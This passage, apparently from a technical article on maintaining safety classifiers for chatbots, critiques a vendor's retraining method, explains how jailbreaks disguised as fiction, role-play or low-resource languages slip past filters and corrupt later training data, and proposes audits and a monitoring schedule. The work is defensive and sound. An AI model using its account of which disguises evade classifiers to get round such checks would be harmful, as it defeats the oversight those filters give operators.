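Two of the eight researchers work for Sangfor, and the lead researcher did the work as an intern there. The company also chose which six of the 15 threats to publish.

The test favours SESG in other ways too. Sangfor selected threats that its deployed classifier had handled badly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. The 2023 test had the same problem because it was built from an older OpenAI version's misses. The harmless test items include messages the classifier had wrongly flagged, so 66.9% is not an estimate of how much ordinary role-play it blocked. The scores used to approve each version also appear to be the published results, so any version listed in the table as successful had to score at least 95 on its own threat.

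The harm categories follow the content rules of the place where Sangfor's customers operate, and the category for false territorial claims reflects a national policy. In one example, a question about hot pot falsely calls the Chinese city of Chongqing a South Korean municipality. The rival classifiers ran with their standard prompts, so they never received this rule. Their scores of 27 or less show that they didn't enforce it, but don't establish that they were unable to. The comparison on gambling or dangerous advice is fairer, though policies differ there as well.

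Three tests built from published jailbreak methods provide a more independent check. They contain only harmful prompts, so recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). The final version caught about 89% of the classical Chinese attacks, 94% of the role-play attacks and 86% of those written as logic. AdaptiveGuard caught slightly more of the role-play attacks, about 98%. These results suggest that the final version learned more than the details of Sangfor's own examples, but they don't measure false alarms.

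Performance on six general safety benchmarks stayed about the same or improved slightly over the six rounds. Repeating the process with three other base models, ranging from two to eight billion parameters, gave similar results. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, although all these experiments used Sangfor's data.

SESG closed every threat except an attack in a low-resource language. It failed twice on that attack, and the security team took over. Ming and colleagues explain that the language models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so the data are poor. This is a serious limitation for an operator whose classifier already performs worse outside its main languages. SESG also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from attacks that develop over a long conversation.

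### Training on a log the classifier has filtered

A classifier that blocks messages, or selects them for review, affects the data used to train its successor. Suppose 10,000 messages include 80 plain violations and 20 disguised as fiction. The classifier catches 76 of the plain ones and two of the disguised ones, and reviewers read only what it flags. If the developer treats everything else as harmless, the next training set contains two disguised violations labelled harmful and 18 labelled harmless. The next classifier will probably miss more of the disguised ones. If users notice this and send more of them, the number of confirmed violations could fall while the real number rises.

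When the operator blocks a prompt before it reaches the chatbot, the log also contains no reply to label, so a reply classifier trains on few, if any, answers to the most obviously harmful requests. If the input check later fails, the classifier will have to label replies of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data.

Perspective had a similar effect on research. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training text for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate such models. If researchers use Perspective for both, the evaluation will miss the same kinds of text that the filter missed.

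Even so, training a classifier on its own labels can work. Piet and colleagues had their detector label each week's messages, then retrained it on those labels. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks it caught with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages.

| First human-labelled data | Retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
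| One week | Weekly | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| One week | Monthly | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| One week | Every two months | 98.0 | 96.3 | 99.7 |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on new human labels when it started with a month of human labels, but made it worse than not retraining when it started with only a week. Keeping only the half of the messages the detector was least certain about also removed the benefit, lowering the figure in the top row from 99.8% to 97.8%.

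Completely new attacks were a bigger problem. The self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods that were absent from its data. The researchers caught 51% and 79% of these attacks by testing what the prompts did. They removed the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, inserted ten others, and checked whether a chatbot answered them. This test flagged about 1% of harmless messages in the main dataset, so it is better suited to finding cases for people to review than to labelling training data automatically.

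A random, human-labelled audit sample limits the feedback problem because the classifier does not influence which messages are selected. The operator should draw the sample from all incoming messages, including those it blocks, and hide the classifier's verdicts from the annotators. To audit replies to blocked prompts, the operator can generate those replies separately without showing them to users. It should keep part of the sample for testing only and can add the rest to the training data.

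In the example above, the classifier missed 22 violations, four plain and 18 disguised. If it also flagged 100 harmless messages, 9,822 messages went unflagged. Reading 500 of those at random would turn up about one missed violation on average, with a 32% chance of finding none. Reading 2,000 would turn up four or five on average, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. The operator could identify the disguise from these few messages and then search for more like them.

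SESG avoids part of the problem because customers and red-team exercises supply failures the classifier didn't flag, and the labels follow a description people have confirmed. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data. But they don't describe a random audit, so a harm that nobody reports and that doesn't form a distinct group could go undetected.

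### A monitoring routine

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring of refusals, thresholds and sensitivity by category. The following schedule is a reasonable starting point for an operator with steady traffic, who can adjust the numbers to suit message volume and the consequences of errors.

| What to measure | How often | What triggers action |
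|---|---|---|
| Flag rate by category, language and chatbot version | Daily | A rate outside its range for the past eight weeks: read a sample of the messages |
| Verdicts on a fixed set of 1,000 labelled messages, from the classifier and any outside service | Weekly, and after every update | Any change from the operator's own classifier: look for a software fault. A change from the service: recalibrate thresholds and stop mixing old and new labels |
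| Customer reports, appeals and red-team results | Weekly | Several confirmed errors of the same kind: collect examples and retrain |
| Groups of messages unlike the training data | Weekly | A group of 30 or more: have people judge whether it is harmful |
| Recall and false-positive rate on a random sample of about 2,000 unflagged and 300 flagged messages | Monthly | Either rate clearly outside the agreed limit: find the cause, and retrain if a new threshold can't fix it |
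| Written policy | At every change | A changed rule: relabel the affected examples, then retrain |

The fixed set follows advice from Pozzobon and colleagues that maintainers of public benchmarks rescore a control set whenever they add a model. Because its messages never change, the fixed set can reveal a change in the service but not in users. The monthly sample can reveal changes in users because it contains new messages each time.

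An operator that checks 20 categories every month at the usual 95% confidence level should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. It should read a second sample from a category before retraining because of a single bad result. A severe failure, such as a working jailbreak for weapon instructions, justifies acting at once.

Before replacing the classifier, the operator should run the new version alongside the old one for a few days without letting it block anything, and have people read the messages on which the two disagree. The operator should also compare the new version's score on each earlier threat with the best score of any version so far, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed, and measure false alarms on a fresh random sample. After the switch, the operator should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.
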